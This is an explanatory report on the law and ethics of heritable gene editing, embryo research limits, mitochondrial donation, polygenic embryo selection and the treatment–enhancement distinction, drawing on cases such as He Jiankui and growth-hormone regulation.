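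2. The scientist waits 60 days, unless ministers shorten the period. Starting early can bring six months in prison.
3. During that time ministers can order changes or stop the project if it does not follow official guidelines.
4. After the work begins, the scientist must keep records, and officials may inspect the laboratory. Ministers can still halt the work.

Scientists who fail to notify the government or who disobey an order face up to a year in prison. Under the old guidelines, the government could do little more than announce that a project had broken the rules, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止* (2026). The new law will also cover research that makes eggs or sperm from stem cells.

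Article 3 of Japan's law makes no reference to motive. The same ban applies whether a couple want to spare their child a fatal disease or have a taller child, and a prosecutor does not have to prove which they intended. Much of the public discussion in Japan, however, was about enhancement. Asia News Network's *Genome-editing of babies to be banned in Japan under government-proposed bill* (2026) mentions concern that parents could use editing to improve a child's physical traits or intelligence. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) describes the law as a measure against babies altered to suit their parents' preferences.

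The editing law's stated reason is that editing could cause unpredictable genetic changes, with serious effects on the child, later generations and society. The law requires the government to review it within five years of its taking effect. Japan's cloning law, 文部科学省's *ヒトに関するクローン技術等の規制に関する法律* (2000), gives the preservation of human dignity as a reason, but the editing law does not mention dignity. Evidence of safety would therefore weaken the case for the editing ban more than the case for the cloning ban.

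### Reproductive cloning and research cloning

To clone a mammal, scientists remove the nucleus of an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. The egg can then develop into an embryo with almost the same DNA as that animal. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments then began to consider how to respond if somebody tried to clone a human.

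Reproductive cloning and research cloning begin with the same steps, which produce a cloned embryo. Reproductive cloning then involves transferring the embryo to a womb so that a baby is born. In research cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for a few days and take stem cells from it, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. They hoped to make tissue that would match a patient's own.

Almost every government wanted to forbid cloned babies, but governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, because extracting stem cells destroys the embryo. Some people regard that as killing a human being. Others think that an embryo of a hundred or so cells has little moral status, and that research which might help patients justifies destroying it.

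Britain allowed research cloning and banned reproductive cloning. The 1990 act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but a cloned embryo is created without fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court therefore ruled that the act did not apply to cloned embryos, which left human cloning unregulated. Within three weeks Parliament passed a one-page law making it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. A higher court later reversed the ruling. In 2004 the fertility regulator, the HFEA, issued its first licence for research cloning.

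Japan regulates research cloning separately from reproductive cloning, which let it change one rule without the other. Its 2000 law forbids transferring a cloned embryo to a womb and leaves the creation of such embryos to further regulation. At first the government did not allow research cloning. In 2008 an expert committee agreed to permit it under strict rules, while reproductive cloning remained a crime, as Nature's *Japan to Allow Limited Human Embryonic Cloning* (2008) reported. The 2026 editing law has the same structure.

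The United Nations failed to agree on a binding ban on reproductive cloning because countries disagreed about research cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning alone, which nearly every country could have accepted. The United States, the Vatican and others insisted that it cover research cloning as well. In 2005, after more than three years of argument, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", which each side could interpret in its own way. The US Congress had the same dispute and has never passed a federal ban on reproductive cloning.

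A ban on transferring a cloned embryo to a womb is fairly easy to apply, because transfer is a distinct medical procedure that needs a woman's participation and a skilled doctor, and a DNA test could later prove that a child was a clone. Such bans settled the question of cloned babies in the countries that adopted them, but left the moral status of the embryo unresolved. That dispute became less urgent after Japanese scientists showed in 2006 and 2007 how to turn ordinary body cells into stem cells without making an embryo, which removed much of the medical reason for research cloning.

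### The 14-day limit

Countries that allow embryo research usually limit how long scientists may grow an embryo, most commonly to 14 days. An American government ethics board proposed the 14-day limit in 1979. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock made it influential in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into the 1990 act.

The committee chose a biological event, the appearance of the primitive streak. This faint line appears on the embryo around day 14 or 15 and marks where the head-to-tail axis of the body will form. Before then an embryo can still split into identical twins, so some people argue that it is not yet a single individual. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel anything.

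Warnock thought the law needed a precise limit even though moral argument could not supply one. British law therefore forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first, not counting any time it spends frozen. An inspector can check the date in a laboratory's records without taking a view on when life begins. The choice of 14 days does not prove that an embryo acquires rights on day 15. People who believe human life deserves full protection from conception saw no reason to allow two weeks of research, and some scientists would have preferred a later limit.

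For more than thirty years the limit had almost no effect on research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for much longer than a week. It began to prevent feasible experiments in 2016, when teams in Britain and the United States kept some embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule.

Several expert bodies have since proposed changing the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took culturing embryos for longer off its list of forbidden activities and asked for a public discussion about it. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023. The HFEA backed the same limit in November 2024, but only Parliament can change the British rule.

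Supporters of a 28-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab point out that the heart and the beginnings of the spinal cord form in the third and fourth weeks, when many birth defects and miscarriages originate. Scientists have very little tissue from this period. They can study later stages with tissue that women donate after an abortion, which gives supporters a reason to set the limit at 28 days.

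Opponents say that the biological facts behind the old limit have not changed. They ask why anyone should trust a new limit if legislators move the old one as soon as scientists can reach it. Supporters answer that the limit was always a compromise between the value of research and respect for the embryo, and that the value of the research has risen. Both points seem partly right. The rule can be a reasonable compromise and still lose public trust if legislators move it whenever it starts to restrict research.

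Japan has so far kept the 14-day limit on embryo research. Draft guidelines published in October 2026 repeat the limit for research on embryos that the new editing law does not cover, 日本時事新聞 reports. They would also let scientists create only the minimum number of embryos they need, and bar them from working in a room with equipment for transferring an embryo to a womb.

The 14-day limit also does not clearly apply to embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells without fertilising an egg. Some models already resemble embryos of about 14 days. Most laws do not count them as embryos, because there is no evidence that they could develop into a baby. As the models become more like embryos, that distinction will become harder to defend, and legislators will have to decide what the limit is meant to protect.

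### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are small structures in the cell that release energy from food. They carry 37 genes, separate from the roughly 20,000 in the nucleus. Children inherit these mitochondrial genes only from their mother, and faults in them can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Some women carry so many faulty mitochondria that choosing among their embryos is unlikely to give them a healthy child.

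Mitochondrial donation replaces the faulty mitochondria in a mother's egg with those of another woman. British doctors have used a version called pronuclear transfer. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm, remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg, and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from the parents and the 37 mitochondrial genes from the donor. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable.

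Britain's ban on altered embryos would have covered mitochondrial donation, but a 2008 amendment allowed ministers to make an exemption only for preventing serious mitochondrial disease. Before they did so, the fertility regulator, the HFEA, held a public consultation, and experts reviewed the safety evidence several times. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

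A clinic needs two kinds of permission. First, the HFEA must license it for this treatment, after checking its equipment and the skill of its embryologists. Newcastle Fertility Centre obtained the first such licence in 2017. Second, an HFEA committee must approve each patient, after finding that her eggs carry a particular risk of faulty mitochondrial DNA and that a child with the fault would have a significant risk of serious disease. The HFEA also decided that clinics should offer the treatment only if embryo testing is unsuitable or unlikely to work, and should plan to follow the children's health.

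By July 2025 the committee had approved 35 patients. That month the Newcastle team reported the births of four girls and four boys, including identical twins. Twenty-two women had begun the procedure, and one of them was still pregnant. All eight children were healthy at birth or had recovered from early problems that the doctors did not attribute to the technique.

A few of the mother's mitochondria are always carried over with the nuclear DNA. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level at which doctors would expect disease. That share can change as a child grows, and eight young children are too few to establish long-term safety.

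The exemption was workable partly because it is easy to define. Mitochondrial genes are few and physically separate from the other genes, and they have no known influence on appearance or personality, so hardly anyone would seek the treatment as an enhancement. Requiring approval for each case also keeps the number of treatments small.

The political argument was harder. The government said that the treatment was not genetic modification, which it defined as a heritable change to the DNA in the nucleus. Critics accused it of choosing the definition to suit the policy, and they had a point, since the treatment does change which genes a child inherits. Some also warned that Britain had accepted heritable changes in principle and would find it harder to refuse the next one. So far it has not allowed another. Ministers cannot extend the exemption to edited nuclear DNA without a new act of Parliament.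 But Parliament has never had to decide whether it would refuse a safe edit that prevented an equally serious disease.

Australia legalised mitochondrial donation under licence in 2022. In the United States, an expert panel told the FDA in February 2016 that trials could be ethical if doctors at first transferred only male embryos, because men do not pass on their mitochondria and the change would end with them. But a budget rider that had become law seven weeks earlier barred the FDA from accepting applications for such trials.

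## Has the ban on gene-edited babies held?

Only one scientist is known to have broken the ban. He Jiankui edited the embryos of three children, born in China in 2018 and 2019. That is a good record for a patchwork of national rules, some of which carry no penalties. But there might have been few gene-edited births even without a ban, because editing an embryo is still very unreliable and is seldom the best way to have a healthy child.

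### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He used CRISPR to edit CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter immune cells. Some people, mostly of European descent, are highly resistant to HIV because they inherit two copies of CCR5 with the same 32 DNA letters missing. He Jiankui wanted to give children similar resistance, and recruited couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not.

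The children did not need the edit to avoid catching HIV from their fathers. Clinics can already prevent that by washing the sperm before fertilisation, and He Jiankui's team did so. The possible benefit was protection from HIV later in life, which ordinary precautions also provide. The possible harms included unintended mutations and, because CCR5 helps the body fight some other infections, a greater risk from West Nile virus.

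He Jiankui got past review mainly by fraud. According to Chinese state media's account of his court case, he and two colleagues forged an ethics certificate. Chinese clinics could not give fertility treatment to people with HIV, so the team had other men take the fathers' blood tests. They also misled doctors into unknowingly transferring edited embryos. He had taken unpaid leave from his university, and provincial investigators said he had raised the money himself. He entered the clinical trial in China's public registry only in November 2018, after the birth of twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. Several American scientists had heard about his plans or the pregnancy, and some urged him to stop, but none made what they knew public.

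He Jiankui's edits did not achieve what he intended. Neither girl has the natural 32-letter deletion. In Nana, CRISPR removed four letters from one copy of the gene and added one letter to the other, which probably disables both. In Lulu, it removed 15 letters from one copy and left the other intact, so she is probably not resistant to HIV. He Jiankui knew this from testing her embryo and transferred it anyway. Nobody had tested whether the new mutations protect against HIV. Scientists who later read his unpublished manuscript saw signs of mosaicism, in which different cells in the same embryo carry different edits.

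In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. His two colleagues received shorter sentences, one suspended. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research, and he has not announced any further pregnancies.

The ban failed to stop a scientist who was willing to lie, and it was enforced against him only because he publicised the result. The ban may still have deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but would ask the authorities first. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov has not reported a pregnancy.

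### Treatment abroad

Mitochondrial replacement, which Britain licenses as mitochondrial donation, shows how easily a fertility treatment can move to another country. John Zhang, who ran a New York fertility clinic, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. In New York, his team moved the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg and fertilised it with the father's sperm. They then shipped a frozen embryo to Mexico and transferred it there, and a boy was born in April 2016.

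Zhang told New Scientist that Mexico had "no rules". Mexican legal scholars later argued that he had probably broken the country's federal regulations on research and fertility treatment, but nobody prosecuted him. The transfer took place in 2015, before Congress passed its budget rider against heritable changes, but the FDA already required permission for such treatments and had not given any. In August 2017 it told Zhang to stop marketing the technique and said that he could not lawfully export embryos made with it either.

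The boy had a low level of faulty mitochondria, about 2% to 9% in the tissues tested, and seemed healthy. His parents declined further tests unless he needed them medically, so doctors learned little about the long-term effects.

Other clinics then used the technique to treat infertility instead. From 2017 a clinic in Kyiv offered it to women whose IVF had repeatedly failed, although there was little evidence that it helped them. A trial in Greece for the same kind of patient produced six children. In one of them, between 30% and 60% of the mitochondrial DNA was the mother's, although the procedure had initially removed nearly all of it. This did no harm because the mother had no mitochondrial disease, but the same reversal could make the treatment useless for a family trying to avoid passing on such a disease.

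### Companies that want to edit embryos

In 2025 at least three American companies planned to develop heritable editing. The best funded is Preventive, in San Francisco. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington trained in CRISPR research, and its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Sharma's *This startup wants to edit embryos* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found the company had raised about $30 million and was considering places such as the United Arab Emirates, where the rules might allow the work.

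Preventive describes its plans more cautiously, promising to publish all its findings and to hold no human trials until it has established that editing is safe. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can do safety research now and look for somewhere to use the results later. It is also unclear how permissive the Emirates would be. A 2020 survey of national policies by Baylis and colleagues listed the country among five that forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, with possible exceptions, so even if research were allowed there, a clinic might not be allowed to transfer an edited embryo.

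The scientists Sharma quotes doubt the stated purpose as well as the timing. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, thinks the real aim of such companies is "baby improvement". Armstrong has talked about children with stronger bones and a lower risk of heart disease, and both aims lie near the boundary between prevention and enhancement.

The other two companies have closed. Cathy Tie, who started Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". Bootstrap Bio, in California, had wider aims, which Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) says included enhancing desirable traits. Manhattan Genomics shut down soon after announcing its scientific advisers in October 2025, and Bootstrap Bio stopped work late that year. A WIRED report, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society,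 attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict.

In March 2026 Tie launched another company, Origin Genomics, to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. It has promised to work only in the United States, under independent ethics review. Under the rider, it can study embryos there but cannot get permission for a trial that starts a pregnancy. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its technology on cells by September. Its critics think publicity may matter as much as laboratory results. When the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, invited Tie to a public debate, the Center for Genetics and Society asked in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* whether the institute was helping to normalise embryo editing.

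### What the 2026 embryo studies found

He Jiankui used ordinary CRISPR, but early human embryos repair its cuts badly and can lose part or all of a chromosome. Scientists hoped embryos would tolerate base editing better, because it does not cut through both strands of the DNA. In 2017, Chinese researchers tried it on embryos with an extra set of chromosomes, which cannot develop into healthy babies (Li, Liu and colleagues, *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*). In June 2026, two teams reported results from embryos that clinics might otherwise have used.

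A team at Columbia University under Dieter Egli edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and a pair of genes for fetal haemoglobin. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A Cambridge team under Kathy Niakan disabled a gene called NANOG in embryos to learn what it does. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower, Orsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these embryos could not properly form the cells that later make the body. Neither team transferred an embryo to a womb.

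| | Columbia | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos that kept developing for several days | 8 of 25 injected after fertilisation and 4 of 12 injected during it | 12 of 28 |
| Samples with the intended edit | 65 of 77 single cells (PCSK9) | 39 of 46 biopsies |
| Samples with the edit in every copy of the gene | 47 of 77 | 17 of 46 |
| Large losses of DNA | None in the June results, some in the September results | None in 23 biopsies from 5 embryos |

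The Columbia figures in the table are for embryos that received the editor as a finished protein. When the team instead injected RNA instructions for making the protein, none of 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions.

For comparison, the Columbia team used ordinary CRISPR on seven embryos at the same genes. More than a third of the team's tests on cells from those embryos failed to find the target stretch of DNA, which suggests it was missing or badly damaged. The same test found the target stretch in every sample from the base-edited embryos.

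Base editing was therefore a large improvement, but it still had problems, including edits in the wrong place. The guide RNA for the haemoglobin genes also led the editor to 11 of 14 other sites that the Columbia team checked, and at the worst of these it changed about 37% of the DNA. The guide for PCSK9 was much more accurate, leading the editor to only one wrong site, which it changed in fewer than 1% of cases. Bower and colleagues checked ten sites where unintended edits were likely and found changes in no more than 0.15% of the DNA. But in 10 of their 12 most developed embryos, the editor also changed a second letter close to the intended one. That change is harmless in NANOG, but a similar change in another gene might not be.

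Mosaicism may be harder to solve. Jerabek and colleagues found it in seven of the nine embryos in which they could compare several cells. Clinics test cells from the embryo's outer layer, which becomes the placenta. In a mosaic embryo, those cells may carry the right edit while the cells that form the child do not, so a doctor would have no reliable way to check the result before a pregnancy. The team thinks that editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA, could avoid the problem, but they had too few embryos to show this.

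The evidence on chromosomal damage also changed within three months. The June paper's title described embryos "without chromosomal alterations". When *Nature* published the study in September, Columbia University announced that base editing had caused some large deletions, though far fewer than CRISPR. The university's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* also describes experiments in which the edit reached every cell of the embryo, but Egli concludes that safe clinical use is currently impossible. A company relying on the June results would have underestimated the risk to a child.

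The studies also affected the politics. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, said of the Columbia paper, "The cat's out of the bag" (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, Scientific American). Such research gradually weakens the safety objection that many of the bans depend on.

### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Parents who want a more intelligent child can already try embryo selection, which the bans on editing do not cover. American companies including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight calculate polygenic scores for embryos. The expected gain in IQ depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts intelligence:

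expected gain = k × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, the usual measure of spread. R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the genetic score predicts. The formula halves R² because embryos from the same two parents have about half the genetic variation of unrelated people. k is how far the best of several random draws tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

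Suppose that a couple have five healthy embryos and that the score predicts 10% of the variation. Half of 0.10 is 0.05, its square root is about 0.224, and multiplying by 15 gives 3.35 points. Multiplying that by 1.16 gives an expected gain of 3.9 IQ points over choosing an embryo at random. Other assumptions give these results:

| Embryos to choose from | Score predicts 5% | Score predicts 10% | Score predicts 15% |
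|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 5.2 points | 6.3 points |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the scores then available. In 2024 the Guardian reported that the company Heliospect was telling customers to expect more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, a gain that large requires a score that predicts at least about 13% of the variation. This is not absurd for the best recent scores, but ten healthy embryos are more than most IVF patients get.

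Real gains would usually be smaller than the table suggests. Some of a score's apparent accuracy comes from family background, which does not differ between embryos of the same couple. Scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the studies behind them recruited Europeans. Many transfers do not lead to a birth, so some couples use their second or third choice. Even with a gain of four points, the result for any one child is very uncertain, since siblings typically differ by about 12 points.

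British law does not let clinics choose embryos this way, but some patients have found a way around it. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that couples in British clinics were requesting their embryos' genetic data, which they have a right to under data protection law, and sending it to Herasight in the United States for analysis. They could then ask the clinic to transfer a particular embryo. Clinics are not allowed to rank embryos by predicted IQ, but they might not know why a patient prefers one healthy embryo to another.

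The British rule restricts what clinics do, but calculating a score, the step it forbids, requires only a data file and can be done anywhere. Gene editing is easier to control because an embryologist has to handle the embryo. Nobody knows how many British patients have used the loophole, but Herasight's price, reported at up to $50,000, probably keeps the number low.

### A ten-year moratorium, or a route to permission?

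In May 2025 three organisations that represent the scientists and companies behind somatic gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade association. They argued that the technique is unsafe, that mistakes would pass to later generations, and that other ways of preventing inherited disease already exist. Their members also have a commercial reason to distance themselves from embryo editing, because a scandal could turn the public against gene therapy for patients, but the 2026 Columbia results support the safety argument.

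The 2025 proposal resembles one from 2019, when Eric Lander and seventeen others, including Paul Berg of the Asilomar conference, suggested a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted that moratorium. The 2025 call has no more legal force, and the companies it was aimed at do not need these organisations' approval.

People who would permit editing for disease mostly accept that it is not ready, but they disagree about whether a fixed delay is useful and how many families could benefit. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in 2018 that heritable editing could be morally acceptable if it served the future child's welfare and did not increase social division. In 2020 a commission of the American and British science academies proposed limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples who have little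 or no chance of having a healthy child through embryo testing. It would allow only edits that change a gene to a version already common in healthy people. Jerabek and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their own edits would qualify.

There are very few such couples. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, such as the one for Huntington's disease, each embryo has a one in two chance of being free of it. With five embryos, the chance that all five are affected is about 3%. If both parents are carriers of a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, the chance is about 0.1%. Every embryo is certain to be affected only in cases such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis themselves.

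Supporters answer that this count leaves out families for whom testing should work but doesn't. Many embryos never lead to a birth, so discarding half of them can leave a couple with none that succeeds. Jerabek and colleagues suggest that repairing affected embryos could give such couples more chances. That argument depends on editing saving more embryos than it loses. They have not yet shown this, since about a third of the embryos in their experiments reached the later stages.

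In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculate that changing a fairly small number of DNA variants in an embryo could greatly reduce its lifetime risk of common illnesses such as heart disease and Alzheimer's. If that were possible, almost any parent might want editing, and the argument about rare couples would no longer matter. But the calculation assumes that scientists know which variants cause the disease, that changing them has no serious side effects, and that every edit works. The 2026 studies show that the last assumption is far from true even for one or two genes.

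Public opinion on editing babies' genes depends heavily on the purpose. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 72% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, and 60% to reduce the risk of one later in life. Only 19% thought it appropriate to make a baby more intelligent. Support for treatment was less firm than it looks, because most people also said that testing the technique on human embryos would be going too far. When Pew asked in late 2021 how widespread editing to reduce babies' risk of disease would affect society, 30% expected a good effect, 30% expected a bad one, and the rest were unsure.

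People may also use a technology they would not endorse in a survey. Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and could improve their child's chance of entering a leading college, at no cost or risk. About 38% said they would probably use embryo selection for this, and 28% said the same of gene editing. Opposition to enhancement could therefore weaken if the technique became safe and other parents began to use it.

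### The effect of the ban itself

American law blocked both mitochondrial replacement and embryo editing, and both need a skilled embryologist and a clinic. Mitochondrial replacement worked well enough to attract doctors and patients, and within a few years clinics in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece had used it. Embryo editing has not spread this way, although the 2020 survey found 21 countries with no policy or an unclear one. If the law were the main obstacle, somebody would probably have announced a birth in one of those countries by now.

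Technical difficulty is the more likely explanation for most of the gap. A respectable doctor who read the results from Columbia would not transfer an edited embryo, even if the law allowed it. Demand is also weak because embryo testing already meets most of the medical need at far lower risk. Some customers might be more interested in raising their children's intelligence, but no one can sell that yet. Thousands of DNA variants influence intelligence, and even the strongest of the common ones changes a person's expected IQ by a fraction of a point, so editing one or two genes would achieve less than choosing among a few embryos. The closures of Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio fit this explanation, though the law may have contributed by making it hard to promise investors a product.

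But technical problems deter only people who care about them. He Jiankui knew that one of his embryos was only half edited and transferred it anyway, and the tools he used have since become better and cheaper. The main deterrents for a scientist like him are prison and public disgrace, which may have a considerable effect. The bans have also kept companies from openly offering edited embryos in the countries with the most fertility clinics, and led these companies to present their work as safety research.

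The bans caused little or none of the technical difficulty. Britain and the United States both allow the laboratory research, although Congress's refusal to fund it has probably slowed American scientists somewhat. Laboratories in both countries are now working on the faults that make editing too dangerous to use, and as they fix those faults, preventing gene-edited babies will depend more on the law.

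## Can a law allow treatment and forbid enhancement?

Enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a capacity beyond what health requires. Growth hormone can make up for a failing gland or add height to a healthy child. The stimulant methylphenidate can treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or help a student study all evening. Legislators therefore cannot ban such a product without also banning the treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) says that technologies are enhancing only in how they are used, so the developers of almost any product that could enhance people can point to patients it would help.

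### Normal function and welfare

In the 1970s, the philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the best-known account of normal health. He compared each person with a reference class of people of the same age and sex. An organ functions normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction about as efficiently as is typical in that class, and a disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level. On this view, a doctor can say who is ill without judging what makes a life good. Treatment brings a function back to the typical range, and anything that raises it further is enhancement.

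In his 1985 book *Just Health Care*, Norman Daniels used this idea to argue that a society that cares about fair opportunity should pay for care that keeps people close to normal functioning, because illness closes off careers and plans that their talents would otherwise allow. In his view, such a society has no similar duty to make everyone equally talented.

Daniels's argument settles who should pay, but it is not enough to justify a ban. An insurer may reasonably refuse to buy testosterone for a healthy man, but that does not mean the state should stop him from buying it himself. The usual additional reasons for a ban are danger to the user, pressure on other people to keep up, and unfairness to those who cannot afford the enhancement or have agreed not to use it. The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans* discusses all three and describes the pressure as a more realistic danger in most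 societies than open compulsion.

Julian Savulescu, Guy Kahane and other philosophers deny that the distinction between treatment and enhancement matters morally. On their welfarist account, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in that person's circumstances. Curing a disease is therefore one kind of enhancement. A person with an IQ of 75 has no disease by most definitions, but may have a harder life than somebody with mild asthma, so a welfarist would question a rule that allowed a drug only for the asthma.

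A regulator would find the welfarist test hard to apply because people disagree about what a good life is, but Boorse's account also needs contested judgements. Disability scholars object that it treats the typical way of functioning as the only good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether engineers should make powered wheelchairs slow down and stop at the distance where a walking person would tire, so as not to enhance their users, a limit hardly anybody would support.

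Medicine often uses simpler tests. One counts anything the profession's standards endorse as treatment, but doctors have repeatedly widened their own field. Another requires a diagnosis, so an intervention is suspect if a doctor can find no recognised disease. Most laws use this test because a diagnosis leaves a record that an official can check. But doctors can also widen what this test allows by naming new diseases.

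### Two short boys and a vaccine

In 1990 the paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost described two 11-year-old boys, each likely to grow to about 160 cm (5 feet 3 inches). Johnny had average-sized parents and lacked growth hormone because of a brain tumour. Billy made normal amounts of the hormone but had very short parents. The boys would face the same teasing and the same disadvantages in adulthood, and the hormone might help either of them.

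On Boorse's account, the boys differ because only Johnny has a part of the body that fails to do its job. A welfarist would consider their cases alike. Allen and Fost also thought access to treatment should depend on how disabling the shortness was, not on its cause. They wanted treatment to stop once a child reached the normal range for adult height.

Daniels accepted that the case was hard but defended a line based on disease. He argued that if Billy has a claim to treatment because of bad genetic luck, so does anyone with a plain face or a weak memory, and no health service could meet all those claims. This is a good argument for having a limit, but a weaker one for putting it exactly between Johnny and Billy, because a limit based on severe shortness would also exclude people with plain faces or weak memories.

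The biological difference between the boys is also less clear than the story suggests. Doctors diagnose a deficiency by giving a child a drug that stimulates the gland and measuring the peak level of hormone in the blood. A child can pass one test and fail another. Specialists raised the cut-off as the hormone became more plentiful, particularly after a synthetic version replaced supplies from human corpses in 1985. This moved some children from Billy's group to Johnny's without any change in their bodies.

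On a strict reading of the normal-function account, a measles vaccine is an enhancement, because it gives a healthy child a resistance that people otherwise get only by catching the disease. Nobody proposes to ban it for that reason. The usual fix is to count an intervention as medical if it responds to a recognised disease, including one the person does not yet have. The Council of Europe interpreted its treaty on human genetics this way in 2022.

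Counting prevention as treatment allows the measles vaccine, but it also allows much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would allow a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage, even if the muscles ended up tougher than normal. Most people lose muscle as they age, and in 2016 the American diagnostic code book added an entry for this loss, called sarcopenia, so a drug that keeps a 70-year-old unusually strong can now count as prevention.

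### From an idea to a number

In July 2003, the FDA approved growth hormone for children like Billy, who have idiopathic short stature, meaning that doctors do not know why they are short. The FDA avoided the question of cause by setting a limit on height. A child qualified if he or she was at least 2.25 standard deviations shorter than the average for that age and sex, was growing too slowly to be likely to reach a normal adult height, and had no other condition that explained the short stature.

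About 1.2% of children are that short. Their adult height would be under roughly 5 feet 3 inches for men and 4 feet 11 inches for women, so Billy would be close to the cutoff. In a placebo-controlled trial, years of hormone injections had added an average of 3.7 cm to such children's adult height. A 2006 analysis put the cost at about $52,000 per inch.

A nurse can apply this rule with a measuring rod and a growth chart. There is no special medical reason for choosing 2.25, and boys just above and just below the line have nearly the same lives. Still, two clinics that measure the same child will usually agree, which they might not if they had to judge whether he was suffering enough. The cutoff also prevents parents from claiming the approved use for a child of average height whom they want to become a basketball player.

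FDA approval normally limits only what a company may advertise, so American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved ("off-label"). Growth hormone is a rare exception. A 1990 law makes it a crime to knowingly distribute it for human use unless a physician has ordered it to treat a disease or other recognised medical condition and the government has authorised that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offence involves a minor.

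The US statute on human growth hormone refers to the FDA's list of approved uses, so prosecutors do not have to define enhancement. They also do not have to prosecute users, because the crime is distribution. In 2007 a Pfizer subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million to avoid prosecution for promoting the hormone for anti-ageing, cosmetic and athletic purposes.

The law has not ended the trade. In 2005 the physician Thomas Perls and colleagues estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 Americans had used growth hormone against ageing in 2004, more than ten times as many as in the mid-1990s. Clinics could diagnose adult hormone deficiency, an approved use, in patients whose hormone levels had fallen only because of age. This deficiency is harder to establish than a child's short height, and a clinic that profits from the diagnosis has little reason to be strict.

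### Exemptions in sport

Sport has the most developed rules against enhancement. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a list of banned substances and methods each year. A positive test is normally enough for a violation, even if the athlete did not mean to gain an advantage, although intention affects the length of the ban. Whether an athlete has broken the rule therefore does not depend on anyone's purpose, unless the athlete asks for an exception.

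The list's bans also depend on timing and dose. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* explains that hormones and gene doping are forbidden all year, while stimulants are forbidden only around a competition, starting at 11.59 p.m. the day before. An athlete with asthma may inhale up to 200 micrograms of the drug salmeterol in 24 hours without permission. From 2026, the athlete may inhale no more than 100 of those micrograms within any eight hours, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List*, and must apply for an exemption to take more.

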